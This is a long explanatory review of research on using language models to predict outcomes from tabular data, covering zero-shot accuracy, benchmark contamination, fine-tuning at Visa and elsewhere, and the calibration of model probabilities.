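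Results vary widely around these averages. On the new datasets, GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.995 for telling giant stars from dwarf stars and 0.797 for predicting which students mostly read academic books. Its AUC was 0.545 for identifying machines at risk of failure and 0.522 for predicting whether callers to a health hotline in Kuwait were satisfied, both close to random guessing. Astronomy textbooks explain how brightness and distance distinguish giant stars, but nobody has written down what satisfies callers to this hotline. Different language models also do poorly on different datasets. For postpartum depression, GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.527 and Qwen3-8B had 0.753.

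To see how much of this skill comes from names, Grushina and colleagues removed the column names, the task description, or both. The language models still had no labelled rows.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 0.625 | 0.579 | 0.596 |
| Values and task description | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.660 |
| Values and column names | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.678 |
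| All three | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.733 |

Names and description together add 0.10 to 0.14, about as much as TabPFN gains when its labelled rows increase from 4 to 32. They help the language models less as the prompt includes more labelled rows. With 64 rows, the difference between the fullest and barest prompts shrank from 0.103 to 0.032 for GPT-4o mini.

All of these AUCs are probably too high, because Grushina and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value. They reason that anyone can reverse a ranking that points the wrong way, but a lender with no labelled cases cannot tell when to do so. If that lender used a model with an AUC of 0.40, it would tend to favour the worse applicants, yet the model's reported AUC would be 0.60. The rule also raises TabPFN's results, so its effect on the comparison is unclear.

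It does undermine one piece of advice in the paper, to try zero-shot prediction on tables with an intrinsic dimensionality (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the data vary) below about nine. This advice rests on 35 tables generated from random neural networks, with meaningless column names. GPT-4o mini's zero-shot AUC fell from 0.608 on the simplest tables, with 5 columns, to 0.526 on the most complex, with 50. A model given no names, description or labelled rows has no information about a random rule, so its true AUC should average 0.5 however many columns the table has. Reversing the rankings that scored below 0.5 would raise every average above 0.5. It would raise the averages for narrow tables most, because an arbitrary guess about five weights is more likely to be nearly right or nearly backwards than a guess about 50.

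The case for language models is stronger when some columns contain free text. On eight industrial datasets that mix text with ordinary columns, GPT-4o mini scored 0.687 from the text alone with no labelled rows. With 16 labelled rows, TabPFN-3 Plus got 0.539 from the same text, and CatBoost, which accepts text columns, got 0.543. Sixteen examples are far too few to learn what words mean, which a language model has already learned in pretraining.

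A language model can use its background knowledge to write rules for a whole table instead of predicting each row separately. In *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the column descriptions and a few unlabelled rows, and asked for 20 rules per class, such as high insulin together with a high body mass index for diabetes. A program then counted how many rules each row satisfied. Over nine public datasets, this gave an average AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.664 for an earlier method that asks the model about every row. Smoothing the results across groups of similar rows, which GPT-4o also defined, raised the average to 0.751. The number of calls to the language model doesn't grow with the number of rows.

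### Rounded numbers and no product names

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) shows that language models can retain little predictive skill when the informative words are removed. It matched 67,292 featured launches on Product Hunt, a site where users vote on new products, with funding records. Of these launches, 528 (0.78%) led to a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment, within 18 months. Three of Google's Gemini models estimated each launch's probability of leading to a Series A round from 11 facts, including rounded counts of votes and comments, the daily rank, the number of makers and a broad category. The data kept labels such as "upvotes", which showed what the numbers measured, but left out the product's name and description.

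The comparison used 6,753 launches, 53 of which succeeded. Because successes were so rare, Ihlamur and colleagues used average precision. To calculate it, they found the share of successes among all launches ranked at least as high as each successful launch, then averaged those shares. A random ranking scores about 0.008.

| Model | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.825 |
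| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.697 |

The Gemini models clearly beat chance, but logistic regression beat them. With only 53 successes, the intervals for average precision overlap heavily, so the AUC column is the better evidence. An ensemble of fitted models reached 0.126, but Ihlamur and colleagues had chosen it from 144 configurations using these same launches, and it scored 0.037 on new ones.

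The comparison favored the regression, which learned from 47,071 launches, 372 of them successful, and used about 60 features, while each Gemini model had 11 facts and one untuned prompt. The result still shows that background knowledge, such as what an upvote is, does not replace data on several hundred known successes. The prompt also stated the base rate of 0.78%, but the average predicted probability was 0.5% for the two Gemini 3 models and 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

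### Tables that the model has seen before

Ihlamur and colleagues had good reason to remove the names. One of the launches was Lovable, which raised $200 million 237 days later and made the news. A language model trained after that could reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

Language models may have seen the answers to benchmark tables during training, a problem researchers call contamination. The Adult table of US census incomes, the Titanic passenger list and the iris flower measurements have been on the web for many years with the answers included. If a model would get 70% of rows right on an unfamiliar table but has memorized the answers for a fifth of the rows in a benchmark, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% on that benchmark. It would have no memorized answers for a lender's private loan book.

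Early results deserve some suspicion for this reason. In 2023 Hegselmann and colleagues introduced TabLLM, which writes table rows as text and fine-tunes a language model on a few labelled ones. With 16 labelled rows, TabLLM beats logistic regression on three of the seven public tables for which Lee and colleagues list figures, including Adult (0.832 against 0.752). According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), nearly all of TabLLM's test tables carry a high risk of contamination, and none of the five papers it reviewed on language models and tables had checked for it.

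The simplest way to check whether a model has memorized a table is to show it a few rows and ask for the column names, or show it the column names and ask for the first rows. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o recovered the column names of a public heart disease table exactly, including "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG", and produced realistic rows.

A model's failure to recite a table's rows is only weak evidence that it has not seen the table. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) found that six open models could not complete a single row of Adult in 250 attempts each. The paper then used an easier test with five-way multiple-choice questions. Some questions hide a fifth of a row's columns and ask for the missing values, and others ask which of five complete rows is real. A model that has never seen the table should do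 no better than chance. All six models in the paper's final list beat chance on Adult and Titanic, and most did on iris and a table of credit card defaults. The test found no sign of exposure to four other public tables, including the Pima diabetes data. Larger models showed stronger signs of exposure, so contamination can make a larger model look like a better predictor.

This test partly detects knowledge of which values are typical, because accuracy on the Titanic data stayed fairly high even after Silvestri and colleagues shuffled the values within each column. The test also doesn't measure how much the prediction scores are inflated.

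Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different check. They left every row of one class out of the training data and asked Claude to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt never sees the right label, so it scores zero, as all eight classical methods did. Claude labelled the breast cancer and iris data almost perfectly, and got much of the wine and banknote data right, even without column names. Claude had probably memorized the datasets. However, the classes in these tables are easy to tell apart, and the instructions mentioned a class 0 and a class 1, so Claude may have noticed that the test rows looked unfamiliar and given them the missing label.

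Ding changed the inputs to test whether the models recognised the datasets. Replacing column names with neutral ones had a weak and inconsistent effect. Replacing each number with its decile, so that a glucose reading becomes "8 on a scale from 0 to 9", pushed the GPT-4.1 models towards chance on the tables where they had beaten it. A logistic regression fitted to the same deciles lost at most 0.09 of AUC. Perhaps the models recognise exact rows, or perhaps they know what a glucose level of 180 implies but can't do much with "8". Ding doesn't claim memorisation. The TabLens result on column names is better evidence because it covers 24 datasets, while Ding's covers six, with at most 100 test rows in each.

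The most direct way to estimate the inflation from contamination is to test models on datasets published after their training. In TabLens, GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.067 lower on the new datasets than on the established ones. The new datasets are probably harder, because TabPFN's average also fell by 0.043 even though it has no memory of the old tables' rows. Qwen3-14B's fell by 0.042. These results suggest that contamination adds little to the scores of these small models, though eight datasets are limited evidence and the same may not hold for much larger models.

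### How many labelled rows a fitted model needs

Collecting labelled cases costs money and time, so the practical issue is how many it takes before a fitted model overtakes the language model. Ding answers this with learning curves. The error of a fitted model usually falls with the number of training rows N roughly as

$$\text{error}(N)=aN^{-b}+c$$

where c is the error that remains with unlimited data. A zero-shot language model has a constant error, e. The two are equal at

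$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{a}{e-c}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose a fitted model trained on n rows has an error (1 − AUC) of a·n^(−b) + c, where a is 1, b is 0.5 and c is 0.15. A language model with an AUC of 0.75 has an error of 0.25, so the fitted model overtakes it after (1/0.10)² = 100 rows. If the language model's AUC is 0.80, the fitted model needs 400 rows.

Ding compared four or five kinds of fitted model per table with the best of eight prompt set-ups for the GPT-4.1 models, chosen after seeing the results, which favoured the language model. The fitted model predicted better in 86% of the 70 usable comparisons using no more labelled rows than the table already had, and in 40% it did so at the smallest training size tested. When it overtook the language model between those sizes, it needed a median of 5.9% of the training rows, or about 47 rows for a table with 800. Gradient boosting overtook the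 language model on every table except one of synthetic data on employees leaving their jobs.

Ding used small models and had them answer with a class, which wastes information. Asking for a probability instead raised their AUC by a median of 0.04 and would push the crossover somewhat later. Going from no examples in the prompt to five cut the error by a median of 0.062, but adding more did very little. The fitted exponent for added examples was 0.019, against about 0.5 for training a model, so doubling the examples removes about 1% of the avoidable error, compared with about 29% for doubling the training data.

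TabLens puts the crossover earlier, because TabPFN makes better use of few rows than a boosted tree does. These are average AUCs on the 24 established datasets:

| Labelled rows | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | – | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

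TabPFN starts to outperform zero-shot language models somewhere between 8 and 16 labelled rows. If the language models see the same labelled rows, it overtakes them between 16 and 32, and the gap keeps widening with more rows. Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 8 labelled rows, plain logistic regression averaged 0.686, above the 0.664 from asking a language model about each row. With 16, it reached 0.723, just below the rules GPT-4o wrote.

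Row counts can be misleading when the outcome is rare. In 19 of the 24 TabLens datasets, more than a fifth of the cases have the outcome, so 16 rows contain several examples of each kind. At a default rate of 4%, 16 loans contain on average less than one default, and it takes about 400 loans to collect 16 defaults. A new lender with 100 finished loans and four defaults therefore has far less to learn from than it would with 100 rows in which the outcome was common.

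## Does training a language model on an organisation's own records close the gap?

Adding labelled rows to a language model's prompt helps little after the first few. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on the rows, which changes its weights, and it can use as many rows as the organisation can process. In November 2026, Visa reported that a small language model fine-tuned on billions of payment records slightly outperformed Visa's production model. On smaller datasets, statistical models have done better in most tests.

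### How fine-tuning produces a risk score

A program writes each past record x as text and adds the known outcome y as a single token, 1 or 0. The language model computes a probability for every token that could follow the record, and the training loss depends only on the probability of the correct label:

$$L=-\ln P(y\mid x)$$

If the outcome happened and the model gave the token "1" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. This loss is the logarithmic score, so with enough data, training pushes the probability towards the outcome's frequency in the training records. To score a new record, the program leaves out the label and divides the probability of "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "0". Cruz and colleagues did the same with answer letters, but here training has tied the two tokens to real outcomes.

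Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe Visa's version in *VRLLM*. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, an open Meta model with about a billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained only small added matrices with 22.5 million parameters, a technique called LoRA. Each payment has hundreds of fields and takes up 600 to 1,300 tokens.

Visa does not name the outcome, an extremely rare event. Dou and colleagues kept every payment with the outcome but only three to ten times as many without it, which inflates the raw scores. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the rate in the training data is 1 in 10, a raw score of 0.50 corresponds to a real risk of about 0.9%, by Elkan's correction for a changed base rate. Visa corrects its scores with an internal method.

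### Visa's results

The test payments came later than the training payments. Dou and colleagues measured each model's recall (the share of payments with the outcome that the model flags) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of ordinary payments that it wrongly flags). Visa keeps that rate secret. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is close to average precision.

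| Model | Recall at the fixed rate (%) | PR-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VRLLM and production model, averaged | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| VRLLM | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Visa's production model | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| DCNv2 (neural network) | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| LightGBM | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| XGBoost | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| TabPFN-3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

Dou and colleagues built the test set for this study, so the absolute figures do not describe Visa's real operations. Both measures depend only on how a model ranks payments, so the test does not show whether the scores are calibrated. Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3, the tabular foundation models in the table, used 800,000 labelled payments as context, while the other models trained on the full data.

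### Were the tree models handicapped?

The trees probably could have done much better. Visa's data has more than 50 million merchant names, and the tree models received each one as an arbitrary number. XGBoost treated those numbers as ordered, so it could only split merchants at a threshold, such as whether the number is below 2,400,000, which groups merchants that have nothing in common. According to XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, XGBoost has been able to split on sets of categories since version 1.5, but Dou and colleagues did not use that option. They did use LightGBM's equivalent, but for fields with very many categories, LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* recommends treating the field as numeric or embedding the categories (representing each one by a short list of numbers).

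The usual remedy is target encoding, which replaces each merchant with its past rate of the outcome. One common form pulls that rate towards the overall average p̄ when the merchant has few payments:

$$\text{code}=\frac{k+m\bar p}{n+m}$$

k is the number of the merchant's n payments that had the outcome, and m sets how strongly the code is pulled towards p̄. If p̄ is 0.1% and m is 1,000, a merchant with the outcome in 3 of 100 payments gets a code of 0.36%. *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (2021) found that versions of this approach outperformed traditional methods for fields with many values. Neither tree model used this approach.

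Weak trees are only part of the explanation. Three neural networks with about a billion parameters each, which learned their own numerical representations of merchants, reached only 7.3% to 11.8% recall. But Visa's production model, which its engineers designed for this task and trained on the same labelled data, had more than four times LightGBM's recall. The production model is the fairest comparison for the language model, which led it by 0.8 points in recall and 0.1 in PR-AUC, close to a tie. Dou and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needed much less engineering than the production model. That is a real advantage, although VRLLM used the fields that Visa had already prepared for its earlier models.

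### What the combined result implies

Averaging the two models' scores raised recall to 45.9%, far more than replacing one model with the other did. Both models caught roughly 30% of the payments with the outcome, VRLLM caught another 8.0%, and the production model caught a different 7.9%. Flagging every payment that either model flags would catch about 46% but could produce up to twice as many false alarms. The averaged score reached almost the same recall with no increase in the false-positive rate.

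The two models evidently make different mistakes, and merchant names are a likely reason. When Dou and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary codes, the language model did substantially worse. On merchants absent from the training data, VRLLM kept 81.5% of its usual recall and the production model 68.0%. A new merchant's name may suggest what it sells, which an arbitrary code cannot do. The paper does not report how much the production model would gain from being averaged with a second conventional model of similar strength, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a language model.

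VRLLM also seems to have kept some associations from its original training. In the training sample, the outcome was about equally common among payments in the lowest and highest amount ranges (31.7% and 32.4%). Yet changing only the amount from the lowest range to the highest raised the average score of ordinary payments from 0.157 to 0.606. The altered payments may be unrealistic, since the other fields stayed the same. Still, an organisation should check a fine-tuned model's scores separately for small and large amounts.

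### Why a scale of 1 to 1,000 fails for rare events

Dou and colleagues also tested leading language models that had not been trained on Visa's data. The models scored 10,000 payments, a tenth of which had the outcome, from 1 to 1,000. Every model had zero recall at Visa's false-positive rate, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

When events are rare, the false-positive rate has to be very low. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a model catches 38% of the fraud. If it also flags 1% of honest payments, fewer than 4% of its alerts are real. If it flags only 0.1% of them, about 28% are real. The threshold therefore has to be among the highest scores, where a coarse scale has few values to choose from.

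GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different scores for the 10,000 payments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 114, and some models used 40 to 49, so many payments had the same score. Suppose a model gives its highest score to 30 payments with the outcome and 20 ordinary ones. In a sample with 9,000 ordinary payments, a 0.1% limit on false alarms allows only 9, so the threshold has to be above this group's score. Recall is then zero, even though 60% of the group has the outcome. A score read from token probabilities can take almost any value, which usually avoids such ties.

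The scale also has a minimum score. If a typical payment carries a risk of 0.02%, even a score of 1 in 1,000 is five times too high.

A model can have zero recall in this test and still tend to score payments with the outcome higher than ordinary ones. GPT-6 Astra gave payments with the outcome an average score of 0.26 and ordinary ones 0.09, and newer models generally ranked payments better than older ones. The sample is also small for measuring recall. If Visa's limit is below 1 in 9,000, a single ordinary payment with the top score makes recall zero. The two decision models in the test, which return a probability instead of writing text, also had zero recall. One of them, Perplexity's, put 99.9% of its scores between 0.59 and 0.69.

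### Training on other people's tables

An organisation without billions of records might hope to use a model that somebody else has fine-tuned on many tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* examines Tabula-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on about 4 million tables from the web. On 65 of the 165 test datasets, it was no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Its median advantage over that guess was 2.5 percentage points on yes-or-no outcomes and −0.3 on outcomes with several categories. It had a large advantage of 32.6 points only when it had to say which quarter of the range a number fell in, and many of those datasets were stock prices that also appeared in its training data. For one dataset on which it was 99.6% accurate, all 753 test rows were in the training data with their answers.

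As a control, the paper also trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions with no tables. On the classification datasets, the control was 58.6% accurate, against 47.7% for the base model and 63.5% for Tabula-8B. Learning to follow instructions therefore accounted for about 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement.

Accuracy understates how good a model is when the outcome is rare. On a stroke dataset where 5% of patients have the outcome, even a good risk model would seldom put anyone's risk above 50%, so its accuracy would barely beat that of always predicting no stroke. This problem does not affect the evidence on contamination and instructions. None of the evidence contradicts Visa's result, because Visa trained on its own payments and tested on later ones from the same business.

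### Small and medium-sized datasets

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoostLLM*, borrowed the idea behind boosted trees. They fine-tuned a language model in five rounds, each correcting the errors of the rounds before, and added a description of the path that each row takes through an XGBoost model. These are average precisions, multiplied by 100, over nine public datasets with Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

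| Labelled rows | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 57.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.0 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 78.4 |
| BoostLLM | 59.9 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 83.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning falls behind XGBoost somewhere between 8 and 16 training rows. BoostLLM stays slightly ahead of XGBoost, but the two tie at 83.0 on the six datasets tested with full training sets. Allowing XGBoost 2,000 trees instead of 100 raised its score at 128 rows to 79.5, which removes most of BoostLLM's lead. Wang and colleagues did not compare BoostLLM with TabPFN, which is stronger than XGBoost at these sizes. They also acknowledge that the language models may have seen these public tables in training.

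With tens of thousands of rows, trees have the advantage. *TLRD* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain its predictions. A larger language model received each training row with its true label, summary statistics and similar past cases, and wrote an explanation. A smaller model then learned to produce the explanation and the label from the row alone. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by 100. The last column shows the best of six versions with 8 to 12 billion weights, which favours the method.

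| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-2.5 | TLRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 72.0 | 68.9 | 65.7 |
| Home Credit (loan default) | 29.8 | 29.7 | 26.3 |
| Diabetes 130-US (hospital records) | 42.7 | 34.3 | 38.1 |
| OkCupid (dating profiles) | 58.8 | 55.9 | 56.1 |

TLRD beat TabPFN on two datasets and XGBoost on none, although a version with 27 billion weights reached an F1 of 59.7 on OkCupid, just above the best tree model. F1 depends on where each method sets its threshold, so TabPFN's low F1 on the diabetes dataset may not mean it ranks patients badly. On California house prices, TLRD's typical error was about twice XGBoost's.

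Fine-tuning did even worse on card payments with anonymised columns. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) compared models on the IEEE-CIS fraud data using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Three fine-tuned language models scored 0.44 to 0.53, XGBoost scored 0.73, and TabM, a neural network for tables, scored 0.82. The best language model caught 41% of the fraud with 71% precision. Part of the gap may come from a poor threshold, because the language models gave only a yes or no. A risk score would have allowed a lower threshold to catch more fraud.

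### When fine-tuning pays

Fine-tuning has matched a strong specialised model only where an organisation had an enormous number of labelled records and a field with informative text, as Visa did. More training data can partly make up for missing field descriptions, but it did not make up for missing merchant names. With a million training payments, adding long field descriptions raised VRLLM's recall on validation data from 31.9% to 35.9%, but at the largest scale plain values without descriptions worked best.

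Free text is the other promising kind of field. In *SeqLLM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to find risky merchants on WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, using 4.06 million labelled merchants. Among the 0.01% of merchants with the highest scores, 88.0% were risky when the model was given only profiles and complaints, 70.0% when it was given only payment histories, and 97.0% when it was given both. Li and colleagues did not test a tree model with features drawn from the text, so the result is stronger evidence that the text is useful than that a language model is needed. *LendNova* (2026), a language model that predicts credit defaults from text, still trailed an industrial baseline by 3.63% in AUC. Public benchmarks offer little help because most popular ones contain no free text, according to *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular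 Data With Text* (2025).

Language models handle long numeric histories badly when these are written as ordinary text. At WeChat Pay, giving an existing language model up to 1,000 payment events in words cut its precision from 92.0% to 83.0%. SeqLLM, which gives each event field its own token, reached 97.5% precision.

The computing required also limits the method to large operations. One pass over a billion records of at least 600 tokens each means reading at least 600 billion tokens, and WeChat Pay runs its service on 128 graphics processors. A lender with 50,000 past loans in mostly numeric columns is much closer to the TLRD tests than to Visa, so a boosted tree or a tabular foundation model is the better choice. If that lender also has a field with thousands of employer names, target encoding is a better first step than fine-tuning because it needs less computing. Fine-tuning is worth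 trying when an organisation has millions of labelled records with informative names or text, and the trial should compare it with the best model already in use.

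## Can the probabilities that language models give be trusted?

An organisation with records of millions of outcomes can fine-tune a language model on them to calibrate its probabilities to real frequencies. Most users have no such records and use the model as released. Without this fine-tuning, a model can often rank cases by risk, as in the tests on tables, but its training does little to make its probabilities accurate.

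### Known answers and uncertain outcomes

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, and a model that knows it should give it a probability close to 1. But two loan applicants with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them loses a job a year later. If 12% of applicants with that file default, the best possible risk score for each of them is 0.12, and a score of 0.01 is wrong even for those who repay.

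A lender can see whether a borrower defaulted, but not the true probability that it would. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases for which that probability can be calculated. A program draws facts about an invented company, uses them to determine whether it defaults, and writes a memo that omits some of them. Companies that default and companies that survive can therefore have the same memo, and the program's rules fix the exact probability of default given the memo's contents. For a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, that probability is 0.123.

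Most tests of language models use questions with known answers, on which a capable model can be both accurate and calibrated by answering with high confidence. Cruz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot show whether a model can express a 12% risk.

### How training can push probabilities to the extremes

Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often depends only on whether the answer is right, so it does not penalize guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training with this kind of reward degrades calibration, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improved it.

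Training with a proper scoring rule does not always produce calibrated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained the open model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. They used the logarithmic score as the reward, so the model should have earned the most by reporting accurate probabilities. When trained with GRPO, a common method, the model still became far too confident, with an ECE of 0.29. Training with PPO or RLOO gave an ECE of about 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods (67% to 68%), so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

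The cause is the way GRPO normalizes rewards. The model makes a group of guesses for each question. GRPO takes the reward for each guess, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model guesses 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows each guess's expected reward relative to the group.

| Guess | Without the division | With the division |
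|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.021 | 0.70 |

Without the division, the true value of 0.8 earns the highest reward on average. When the event fails to happen, the logarithmic score penalises 0.9 heavily, but the three rewards are then far apart, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty. When the event happens, the rewards are close together, so the division magnifies the small lead of 0.9. Training therefore favours 0.9, which raises the next guesses and increases the bias. Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, and the ECE fell to 0.04.

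### What the census tests found

Cruz and colleagues' 2024 study, which introduced the folktexts software package, remains the most direct comparison between language models' risk scores and those of fitted models. They tested 17 language models with 2 to 141 billion parameters on five yes-or-no outcomes from US census surveys. The main outcome was whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, tested on 160,000 people. The language models were given no labelled cases, while XGBoost and a logistic regression were trained on 1.5 million. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.00, and the regression had 0.79 and 0.03.

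Eight of the models were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other nine had also gone through instruction tuning, further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. These are some of the results on income:

| Model | AUC, token | ECE, token | AUC, stated | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
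| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Judged by their token probabilities, all the models with at least 8 billion weights ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but none was nearly as well calibrated. Because of its poor calibration, the tuned Llama 3 70B classified only 69% of people correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 74% for the regression, even though its AUC was much better.

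Base models gave nearly everyone a probability too close to 0.5, while tuned models gave too many people probabilities near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, but its confidence went from 7 points too low on average to 22 points too high. Cruz and colleagues also varied how many facts about each person they gave Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income. Across these tests, the standard deviation of the probabilities was 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned version. The tuned version became less confident when it had fewer facts, but not nearly enough.

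Asking the tuned models to state a probability helped most of them. It usually lowered their AUC slightly, probably because they used only a few different numbers and so gave many people the same score. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated when its token probabilities are not, and vice versa.

GPT-4o mini's ECE of 0.05 on income looks good enough to use, but it did not carry over to the other outcomes. These are results for stated probabilities from two tuned models:

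| Outcome | XGBoost AUC | Llama 3 70B AUC | Llama 3 70B ECE | GPT-4o mini AUC | GPT-4o mini ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Employment | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Public health insurance | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Travel time to work | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Change of address | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

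XGBoost's ECE was at most 0.02 for every outcome. Llama was well calibrated on employment and badly calibrated on income, and GPT-4o mini was the reverse. Llama's ECE of 0.05 on changes of address means little, because its AUC there was only 0.52, barely better than chance. At least one language model was well calibrated for each outcome, but it was a different model each time, and identifying it required labelled cases.

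### Do newer models behave the same way?

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) repeated this test on 31 public datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. The median expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the poor calibration was not limited to census data. The errors often followed a different pattern, though, with a model's scores on many datasets all too high or all too low, as if it had identified which facts raise the risk but misestimated how common the outcome was.

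Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs that need no labels, and the spread of the scores worked best. Over 316 prediction tasks, GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72, but it was 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. A model that gives everybody a similar score probably can't distinguish well between people at high and low risk. But a standard deviation of 0.4 is possible only if most scores lie near 0 or 1, so this check finds tasks with good rankings without providing evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

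Later tests have isolated the effect of tuning in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. The average expected calibration error of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the tuned ones. For the tuned versions, it rose to 0.22 with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

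Stated percentages did even worse here, with an average ECE of 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. This seems to contradict the census results, where stating a number helped tuned models, but the difference may come from how the questions were posed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model all four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. Three of every four options were therefore wrong, and tuned models tended to rate whichever option they were shown as correct. The census questions asked for the chance of an outcome without proposing an answer.

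The models expressed especially high confidence in answers that appeared to be their own. When the researchers presented the same answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they asked for it. A lender could run into this effect by asking a model to approve or refuse an application before asking for the probability of default. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for uncertain outcomes, but asking for the probability first is an easy way to avoid the risk.

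The tests that include 2026 models use other tasks and have more mixed results. Dou and colleagues found that the language models that ranked Visa's payments best were also closer to the right overall rate. GPT-6 Astra's average score works out at about 0.11 on a sample where a tenth of the payments had the outcome. The same scores would be far too high for Visa's real traffic, where the outcome is extremely rare.

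In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But they had the success rates of about 20 comparable agents, and they were estimating an average over many tasks. A lender asking about one applicant can't give the model similar data unless the lender has collected past outcomes.

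The pattern from 2024 holds for the open models of 2024 and 2025, and tuning is its main cause. The newest models seem better at judging how common an outcome is, but their scores are still too coarse for rare events. A model calibrated on one outcome also may not be calibrated on another.

### How the wording moves a stated probability

Even if the probabilities that models state were good on average, they would still depend on phrasing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short scenes, each paired with a claim. The model gave the probability of the claim, then gave it again after one new sentence that made the claim more or less likely. All 15 set-ups moved their probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

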